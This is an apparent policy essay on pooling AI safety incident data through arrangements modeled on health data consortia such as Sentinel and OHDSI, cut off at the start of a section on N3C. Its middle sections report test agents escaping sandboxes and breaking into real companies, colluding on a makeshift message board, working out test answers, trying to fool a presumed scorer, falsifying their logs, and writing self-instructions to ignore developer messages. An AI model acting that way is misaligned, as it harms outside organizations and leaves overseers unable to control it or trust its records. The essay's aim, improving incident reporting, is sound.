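# Sharing AI safety incident data through structures modeled on health data consortia

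## What would be shared, and why pooling might help

Companies that build advanced AI models keep records of what goes wrong with them, such as a user persuading a model to bypass its safeguards, a model breaking a rule in a test, or someone using a model to carry out an attack. Other developers could learn from these records, but companies share few of them. Sharing them might reveal how capable a company's unreleased models are, give rivals useful engineering details, supply evidence for a lawsuit, or conflict with competition law, which limits what rivals may tell each other.

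Health research has long had a similar problem. Patient records are confidential, but a drug's rare side effect may show up only in data from more patients than any one hospital treats. One response was the health data consortium, a group of organizations that let researchers analyze their combined records under agreed rules. Whether AI developers could do the same depends first on what they would share.

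### Incidents, near misses, jailbreaks and failure data

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or someone misusing it, caused harm or broke a safety or security limit. For example, if an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own, using software tools) gets out of a closed test environment, that is an incident even if it affects nothing outside. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. The line between the two depends on where a developer sets its limits, which makes them hard to count.

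A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Because it is a technique rather than an event, one jailbreak may lead to thousands of incidents, or to none if a tester finds it early enough. Failure data is the broadest term, covering all records of how models or safeguards failed in testing, internal use or deployment, including failures that harmed no one.

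An incident record might look like this one, which is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Test version of a coding model, eleven days before release |
| Task | Move a practice copy of a customer database to a new server |
| Prompts | Standing instruction to work only on the practice copy; an engineer's request of 40 lines |
| Tool calls | 212 commands. At command 187 the model opened a password file that an engineer had left behind; at 188 it logged in to the live database |
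| Safeguard that failed | A network rule that should have blocked the live database had lapsed after a software update |
| Harm | The model overwrote 1,300 customer entries; engineers restored them from a backup in four hours |
| Fix | Engineers reinstated the rule, deleted the password file and added a monitor that halts any run connecting to an unlisted machine |

If the network rule had held, the same run would have been recorded as a near miss. The table is only a summary. Its "tool calls" entry comes from the transcript, the full log of what the model read, wrote and did. The transcript often includes the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Investigators mostly want the transcript, which is also the part a developer would least like to hand over.

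### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, computing environments with no intended route to the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

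The agents could install software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network. Starting on July 8, they exploited an unknown flaw in the store to reach the public internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they used the credentials to get into Hugging Face's own systems, where they ran code on 41 production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

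Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the information about the incident. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data had leaked. On July 19 an alert went off inside OpenAI, apparently about something else. A day later its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. The two companies didn't realize until then that they were probably investigating the same event.

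OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behavior. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. After six days at OpenAI's offices, they reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

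Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its "flags", the strings of secret data that prove a successful hack, so they effectively had the answers. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got a flag the wrong way, a check OpenAI had not built. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their effort to learn how the scorer worked and to fool it.

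Some agents also learned to falsify their logs, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Even at that scale, it complicates any sharing scheme, because the transcript is the main evidence in an incident record. The investigation was also limited, because OpenAI set the dates and questions in scope and could redact non-public information. There was so much material that the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that they made some judgment calls in drafting partly to avoid discouraging companies from future investigations. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but how well OpenAI responded was outside their remit.

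The warning signs went back two months. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on May 8 tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, a near miss. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and other agents began finding and answering such notes. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents overloaded the store until it went down. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing on July 7, a day before the agents built a new message board.

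A consortium with those May records might have circulated a warning, but only if OpenAI had first recognized the records as a warning sign. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

### Similar break-ins at other developers

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar, and within another day it had found three cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had ended in unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. All six took place in test environments built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers. The instructions said that Anthropic's model, Claude, had no internet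 access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and Claude broke into the real company. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. In the sixth, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The two affected organizations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

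Meta announced on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), configuration errors explained the Meta and Anthropic cases, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped on their own through an unknown flaw. Google was the last to disclose, confirming in September, after a newspaper report, that Gemini models had got into three companies' servers in May (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Google had known since the end of July but thought it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

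Agents from four developers attacked real companies during tests, and each developer told the public separately, but the incidents reported over the summer stem from roughly two underlying failures. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's confirmation that the breaches in its tests at Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI were all one issue. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened in OpenAI's own environment, was separate.

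Even that count varies by source. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the shared issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Public databases are inconsistent too. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries, and it has more than one entry for the Meta event. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) lists harm to property. Anyone adding up entries would count the same event more than once and find conflicting reports of whether it did harm.

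### Rare events and the 3/n bound

The statistical argument for pooling starts from a developer that has seen nothing go wrong. Suppose it carries out *n* test runs and none ends in a break-in. The true rate *p* may still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If every run independently has the same chance *p* of a break-in, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

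(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So a developer with 10,000 clean runs can rule out rates above about 1 in 3,300. Six developers with a combined 60,000 clean runs can rule out rates above 1 in 20,000, if their systems and tests are similar enough to combine.

Anthropic's count shows that rates this low do occur. Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, or 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 runs would have a 65% chance of seeing no break-in, and might reasonably conclude that its tests were secure. Six such developers together would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of pooling, because Anthropic alone had more than twice as many runs as the six hypothetical developers combined. The largest companies would gain more from the variety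 of models and test environments than from the number of runs.

Variety also makes the calculation less reliable, because a pooled bound applies to the average across members. If six developers each contribute 10,000 clean runs, the results are compatible with a rate of zero at five of them and 0.03% at the sixth. The sixth would have learned nothing from the pool beyond what it knew from its own runs. Models differ a great deal even inside one company, so clean runs of this year's model are weak evidence about next year's. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the booby-trapped-package case as a simulation for its September 2026 follow-up, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible in the original case, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

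Runs that share a cause violate the independence assumption. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from one scenario and affected one company, and the problem at Irregular affected four developers at once. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If 60,000 runs are spread evenly over 60 scenarios with a correlation of just 0.01, they are equivalent to about 5,500 independent runs. The bound then rises to 0.055%, which is higher than the one a single developer got by treating its 10,000 runs as independent.

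Some events also go unnoticed. The 3/*n* bound holds only if runs recorded as clean were clean; if reviewers catch only half of all break-ins, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident, dating from January, turned up in them in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further case as severe. A consortium member that searched less thoroughly would report a lower rate and look safer.

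Members would also have to agree on which runs belong in the count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorized actions there. Such a run may show a good deal about how the model behaves, but it cannot help members estimate how often sealed environments fail, because the model was not in one.

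All this makes a single pooled rate harder to get than the formula suggests. The stronger case for sharing may be that other developers can learn where to look from one good record. Anthropic found its incidents, some of which had gone unnoticed for months, because OpenAI had described a different one. A public announcement was enough for that, without a consortium. But announcements seldom come with transcripts. In July Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but withheld the others to protect the organizations Claude had broken into. Irregular wants developers to agree in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts and other forensic evidence.

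### What a health data consortium consists of

Health research has built several such frameworks for patient records, and they are easy to confuse. A research network is a standing group of custodians, the bodies that hold data and answer for how it is used, which agree on rules and formats so that one study can run across all their records. A trusted research environment is a secure computing facility where approved people can analyze data but not remove it, and where staff check the results before release. Federated analysis leaves the data with each member, sends the query to each of them, and returns only summary results. Protected incident reporting is a legal arrangement that lets a hospital describe its own mistakes to an outside safety body without having to give the same report to someone suing it.

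## How AI developers exchange safety information now

AI developers have several ways to tell each other, governments and the public about safety problems. Most are less than two years old, and some exist only as proposals. The oldest operates through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people tend to confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments, ideally before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering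 from it, done mostly by the affected company's staff.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called Hugging Face on July 20 about the stolen credentials, which was incident response, and notified EU authorities, which was incident reporting. Its announcement on July 21 ended up serving as information sharing, because it prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. But because the announcement was public, OpenAI could include only information that was safe for anyone to read.

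The Forum wants to keep sharing separate from reporting because sharing depends on trust. If telling another developer about a jailbreak also creates a duty to tell a regulator, companies will share less. For the same reason, the Forum thinks the law should require reports only of clearly defined, serious incidents, and near misses should generally be shared through voluntary channels. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the voluntary channels working well, and it comes from a body whose members would have to file the reports.

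### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has had a mandate to set up information sharing since its launch in July 2023. At first it arranged briefings about things its members had already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Lawyers and technical experts then spent about a year working out what else the companies could exchange. In March 2025, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed an agreement that lets them share information but doesn't require them to.

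It covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in models. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to manipulate models or get into them without permission. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they work and what traces they leave.
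- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A company that receives such information may use it only in nine ways:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection systems and its intelligence about attackers |
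| Safe development of models | Change safety-related training, for example by generating artificial data to close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures to specific threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known methods of attack |
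| Safety research | Advance safety research and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal safety policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot unusual behavior, unauthorized access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

These terms function as a data use agreement, a contract that says who may use shared data, for what purposes and under what safeguards. Limits on purpose are hard to enforce, however. A company could train its model on a rival's collection of jailbreaks, as the agreement allows, and the model might also get better at following complicated instructions. The company would then have gained a commercial advantage from safety data, perhaps unintentionally, and the rival would have trouble proving it. The Forum's public documents describe legal and technical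 protections for intellectual property in general terms, but they don't mention audits or penalties.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that, almost a year into their information-sharing agreement, Frontier Model Forum members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or cybersecurity that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum's May brief added that shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member companies.

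Outsiders can't check any of this because the Forum has not said in these updates how many items its members have shared, which companies contributed them, how quickly they arrived, or which improvements resulted. They can't tell whether six companies are trading new jailbreaks every day or two of them are doing nearly all the sharing. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a jailbreak repository would help attackers, but a yearly count of items shared and fixes made would reveal very little.

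The break-ins of summer 2026 were a natural test of the agreement, because all four developers involved belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The three updates listed on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page all predate the break-ins. The known timing doesn't suggest that members received a private warning, since Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public announcement.

It's also unclear whether the agreement covers what went wrong. An agent that escapes from its sandbox might count as a capability of concern, under model autonomy. But the failure that affected all four companies was a configuration error in test environments built by an outside vendor, Irregular. The agreement's three categories are flaws in models, attacks on models and capabilities of concern, so on a strict reading it might not have covered a warning about that error, the most useful warning of the summer.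 The Forum plans to extend the agreement to other frontier AI companies, but it has not mentioned vendors.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The break-ins led to a proposal that deals with incidents directly. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, introduced a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (August 4, 2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Red Hat and Hugging Face itself wrote the draft with other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations that NVIDIA had launched a week earlier.

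Under the draft, members would have to report any incident in which an AI system accessed someone else's system without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would also report certain near misses. A member could not excuse itself by saying that the model had treated a real environment as a simulation. That rule would have covered Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

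The deadlines are fairly tight:

- Members notify affected organizations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow.
- They provide an update on their fixes within 90 days.

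Google learned of break-ins at the end of July but did not confirm them until September. If Google had belonged to a working SAFE, and the reporting period had started when it found out, its confidential report would have been due in the first week of August.

Members would also have to preserve evidence, including prompts, tool calls, the agent's traces (step-by-step logs of its activity), and the identities, permissions and credentials it used, which together are most of what an investigator would want. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, compared the harness, the software through which an agent acts, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison works only if the agent can't alter the recording. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had learned to falsify their logs, so a developer would need at least one log that its agents could not write to.

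SAFE would analyze the reports for recurring failures and publish guidance, tests and detection rules. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), the security specialist Jacob Krell says existing systems for disclosing software flaws are poorly suited to this work. When an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no faulty code to patch or vulnerability to catalog. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because companies never publish them.

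Developers' reports of their own mistakes would also be the hardest to get. SAFE has no safe harbor, a rule that protects conduct meeting certain conditions from penalties, so a company that promptly described its own mistake might be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. The drafters are relying on the cybersecurity industry's existing habit of sharing threat information, and an NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But cybersecurity companies mostly share information about attackers. Under SAFE, a developer would describe what its own product did to someone else, which is much more awkward.

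The companies with the most to report are also missing from the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members, and *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) listed Google as absent too. As of early September, the alliance's website still presented SAFE as a request for comments (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*). An exchange without those three companies could still help businesses that deploy agents, but it would include little data from the largest developers' tests of unreleased models.

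### What developers publish about themselves

Most information about incidents now comes from developers' own announcements, which are voluntary and sometimes late. On September 4, a group of outside researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had been nearly inactive for a decade. OpenAI's agents had written them. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and acknowledged not having disclosed it publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks.

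OpenAI then promised a disclosure policy, and on September 16 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six other cases. Misalignment means a model acting against the intentions of the people who built it or gave it a task. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other organizations, take longer. Employees who are overruled after arguing for disclosure can appeal to senior leaders.

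The six reports include details that other developers could use. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe an unreleased model that wrote summaries of its own work so it could continue later. In 27 summaries, it inserted instructions resembling a jailbreak, such as telling itself to ignore messages from the developer. Another model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. Any developer that lets models summarize their own work could check the summaries for such instructions within days.

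OpenAI says it observed the behavior during the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI noticed at least one case months after it happened. A six-business-day deadline doesn't shorten that delay, because it can start only once someone notices the problem.

Public reports reach every developer, including those outside the Forum, and anyone can criticize them. They also reach attackers, journalists and opposing lawyers, which gives companies a reason to leave things out. OpenAI alone decides what counts as a case under its framework. The company says it would like to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

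### Assessors working inside the companies

Since October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors see more than the companies publish. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic compared these staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

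OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This helps because no reporting rule can make a company report what it hasn't recognized. An outside assessor who had seen similar behavior might have understood the notes that OpenAI's agents left each other in May.

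METR is unusual because it now works inside two rival developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and could notice the same failure at both. That is close to the role of an honest broker, a neutral third party that receives confidential data from competitors and passes on only agreed results. But the arrangements the companies announced cover what METR may see and publish. Presumably its staff can't tell one company about a confidential incident at the other. Until METR publishes, it may know that both companies have the same problem without being able to tell either of them.

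### What the law requires developers to report

Governments have started to require incident reports too. Three sets of rules matter most to the large developers:

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Below the threshold, according to the state |
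| New York's RAISE Act | The state, with a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not yet in effect |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | OpenAI notified EU authorities |

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" but defines them narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tampering with them, and loss of control over a model count if they lead to death or injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test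 designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in its first AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The law's deception clause comes closest to applying, since some agents falsified their logs, but someone would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

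Other developers would learn very little even from a report that did qualify. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. State officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Other developers see neither the reports nor the summaries. The closest they will get to a shared lesson is an aggregated, anonymized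 overview that the office must produce each year starting in 2027, which will have little to draw on if few incidents meet the threshold.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

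New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to incidents in the summer of 2026.

The EU's rules reach further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The reporting duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in.

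Still, agents filling up an abandoned wiki don't clearly count as a security breach or serious harm under the EU categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. And once a developer has notified the authorities, the rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

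GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, trials of safe harbors to encourage candid early reports, and a way to ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

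GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about near misses. The Forum worries that broad mandatory rules would bury important signals under minor reports and make companies more guarded with each other. That could well happen if the rules covered every odd thing an agent does. But the summer's events support GovAI on the main point, because the voluntary channels existed and, as far as anyone outside can tell, no early warning came through them. A safe harbor would also address part of the Forum's objection, since companies would have less to fear from reporting. A narrow reporting duty, such as one covering an agent's attempts to leave a sealed environment, would probably produce a manageable number of reports.

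### Plans for new bodies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own organization, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

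The AI body is modeled on FINRA, through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would have no such agency above it, and as of late September its founders had not set out any enforcement powers. They originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order that would have provided it did not get enough support inside the administration. A common standard for incident reports would be valuable even from a weak body, because developers currently describe incidents in whatever form they like.

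The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center under the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Banks, hospitals and electric utilities have had similar centers for years, which collect warnings about cyberattacks from their members and circulate them. The AI center would mainly help organizations that use AI or have to defend against it. It's less clear that a developer would send it a transcript of a failed test.

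At an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland on October 28, 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested an international pilot for sharing information about AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to collect, then test ways to exchange it securely. The pilot would include near misses, even those that no existing rule requires anyone to report.

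Wong also pointed out that nearly everything known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see them fail. Reports from these users would make it harder for a developer to overlook a problem or keep quiet about it. But users rarely see a model's full transcript, and they don't see the tests done before release. The exchange Wong described would also be between countries, so a developer would benefit only if its government passed on the lessons.

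### What developers still can't learn from each other

OpenAI's near miss on May 8, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet, illustrates a gap in how developers share safety information. It did no harm, so it would almost certainly not have met the reporting thresholds in California or the EU. OpenAI could have told the other five members of the Forum, but it had no obligation to. SAFE, OpenAI's disclosure framework and the embedded assessors did not exist yet.

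If all of them had existed, a warning would have been more likely, but other developers might still have received only a few paragraphs. To test whether their own agents would behave the same way, they would need the transcript, the environment setup and an account of which fixes had failed. Companies have no working channel for routinely sharing these. The Forum's agreement might allow it for some incidents, but nobody outside the Forum knows whether members have ever done so. Under SAFE's draft, members would be asked to preserve this kind of evidence, but a company that handed it over would have no legal protection.

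The number of runs in which nothing went wrong is also missing. Anthropic published its total, but neither SAFE's published outline nor California's report form calls for one. With incident reports alone, a developer that runs a million careful tests can look worse than one that runs a thousand careless ones, and nobody can calculate a pooled incident rate.

Even a brief warning in May might have helped, though, since the Gemini break-ins happened that same month.

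## Health research networks: who holds the data and who decides

Health organizations have made detailed records available for shared studies for years, and they have settled the question of control in quite different ways. Three networks cover most of the range:

| Network | Who holds the records | Who approves a study | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel System (US) | Each insurer or health system | The Food and Drug Administration | The FDA, partly from fees on drug companies |
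| OHDSI (international) | Each participating organization | Each organization, for its own records | Participants and their funders |
| National Clinical Cohort Collaborative, or N3C (US) | A federal research agency, which keeps copies | A committee of federal staff, though hospitals can opt out | The US government |

### Sentinel: records stay with the insurers

Clinical trials are often too small to reveal a drug's rare side effects. In 2007 Congress required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, to build a system that would look for such effects once a drug was on sale. The FDA responded by creating Sentinel, which insurers and health systems join by agreement.

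The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes a network in which each insurer or health system converts its records into a shared format and keeps them. When the FDA has a question, the operations center, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, sends these organizations a program to run on their own records. They return summary results, which the center combines. According to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*, the agency can't open the records itself. Drug companies can't either, but a foundation runs a separate program that lets them use part of the network in a similar way.

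As of October 2025, the Sentinel Initiative counted 541.5 million patient identifiers. That is more than the US population, because people who change insurers may get a second identifier. New data were still being added for about 138.7 million members.

A recent study shows what data on this scale can be used for. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. In *Association of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists with Intentional Self-Harm*, Kuzucan, Tran and colleagues compared about 1.16 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who had started an SGLT-2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives adjusted rates of 1.13 and 1.22 cases of self-harm per 1,000 people per year,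 respectively. The hazard ratio, which compares the two rates over time, was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a 19% lower risk to an 8% higher one.

Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But the FDA also combined 91 placebo-controlled trials and found no increased risk. In January 2026 it asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from three weight-loss drugs. The whole process took two and a half years. That is tolerable for a drug that stays on the market for decades, but an AI developer might replace its models several times before a review that long was finished.

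The law also gives Sentinel regular work, because the FDA must determine that Sentinel's main system can't answer a safety question before it can order a company to run its own safety study of a drug on sale. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA advanced 86 Sentinel studies. They contributed to four labeling changes and one product withdrawal, and for 17 the FDA concluded that no action was needed.

HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an 18-month contract with Harvard Pilgrim from March 2026, worth up to $31.7 million, to keep Sentinel running until a longer contract is in place. FDA minutes of its talks with the industry show that drug company fees pay for part of Sentinel. The companies therefore help fund investigations of their own products, but the FDA chooses the questions. AI developers could fund a consortium on the same terms.

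### OHDSI: a network of volunteers

Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI, pronounced "Odyssey") is an international community of researchers and data holders with no legal mandate. Its participants use the same data format, the OMOP common data model, and the same free software. As in Sentinel, they keep their own records and share only combined results (*Real-world data in clinical research*).

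In OHDSI, a researcher writes a study plan and the code for it, then invites data holders to run it. Each holder decides whether to take part, following its own ethics rules. The records stay with their holders, so no master contract is needed for handing them over. In 2024 the community launched the OHDSI Evidence Network to coordinate this work, and participation is still opt-in (Blacketer, 2025, *Characterizing OHDSI Evidence Network*).

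The network's size is hard to measure because an organization can use the format without joining any particular study. A British group of seven data partners alone covers 57 million people, according to OHDSI's *Community Calls*. A European program that helped organizations pay to convert their data to the format had listed 210 data sources in 30 countries by September 2024.

OHDSI's best-known result comes from a 2019 study in The Lancet, in which Marc Suchard and colleagues used nine databases with 4.9 million patients to compare the drugs that people take first for high blood pressure. Patients who started on thiazide diuretics, an old and cheap class, had fewer heart attacks than those who started on ACE inhibitors (hazard ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.95). Each database gives its own estimate, so researchers can also check whether a result holds in different places.

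The drawback is that any member can decline to join a study. Hospitals often decline because they lack staff time. AI developers, especially those with the worst records, would have a stronger reason to decline a study of how often agents escape from test environments.

### N3C: one central copy

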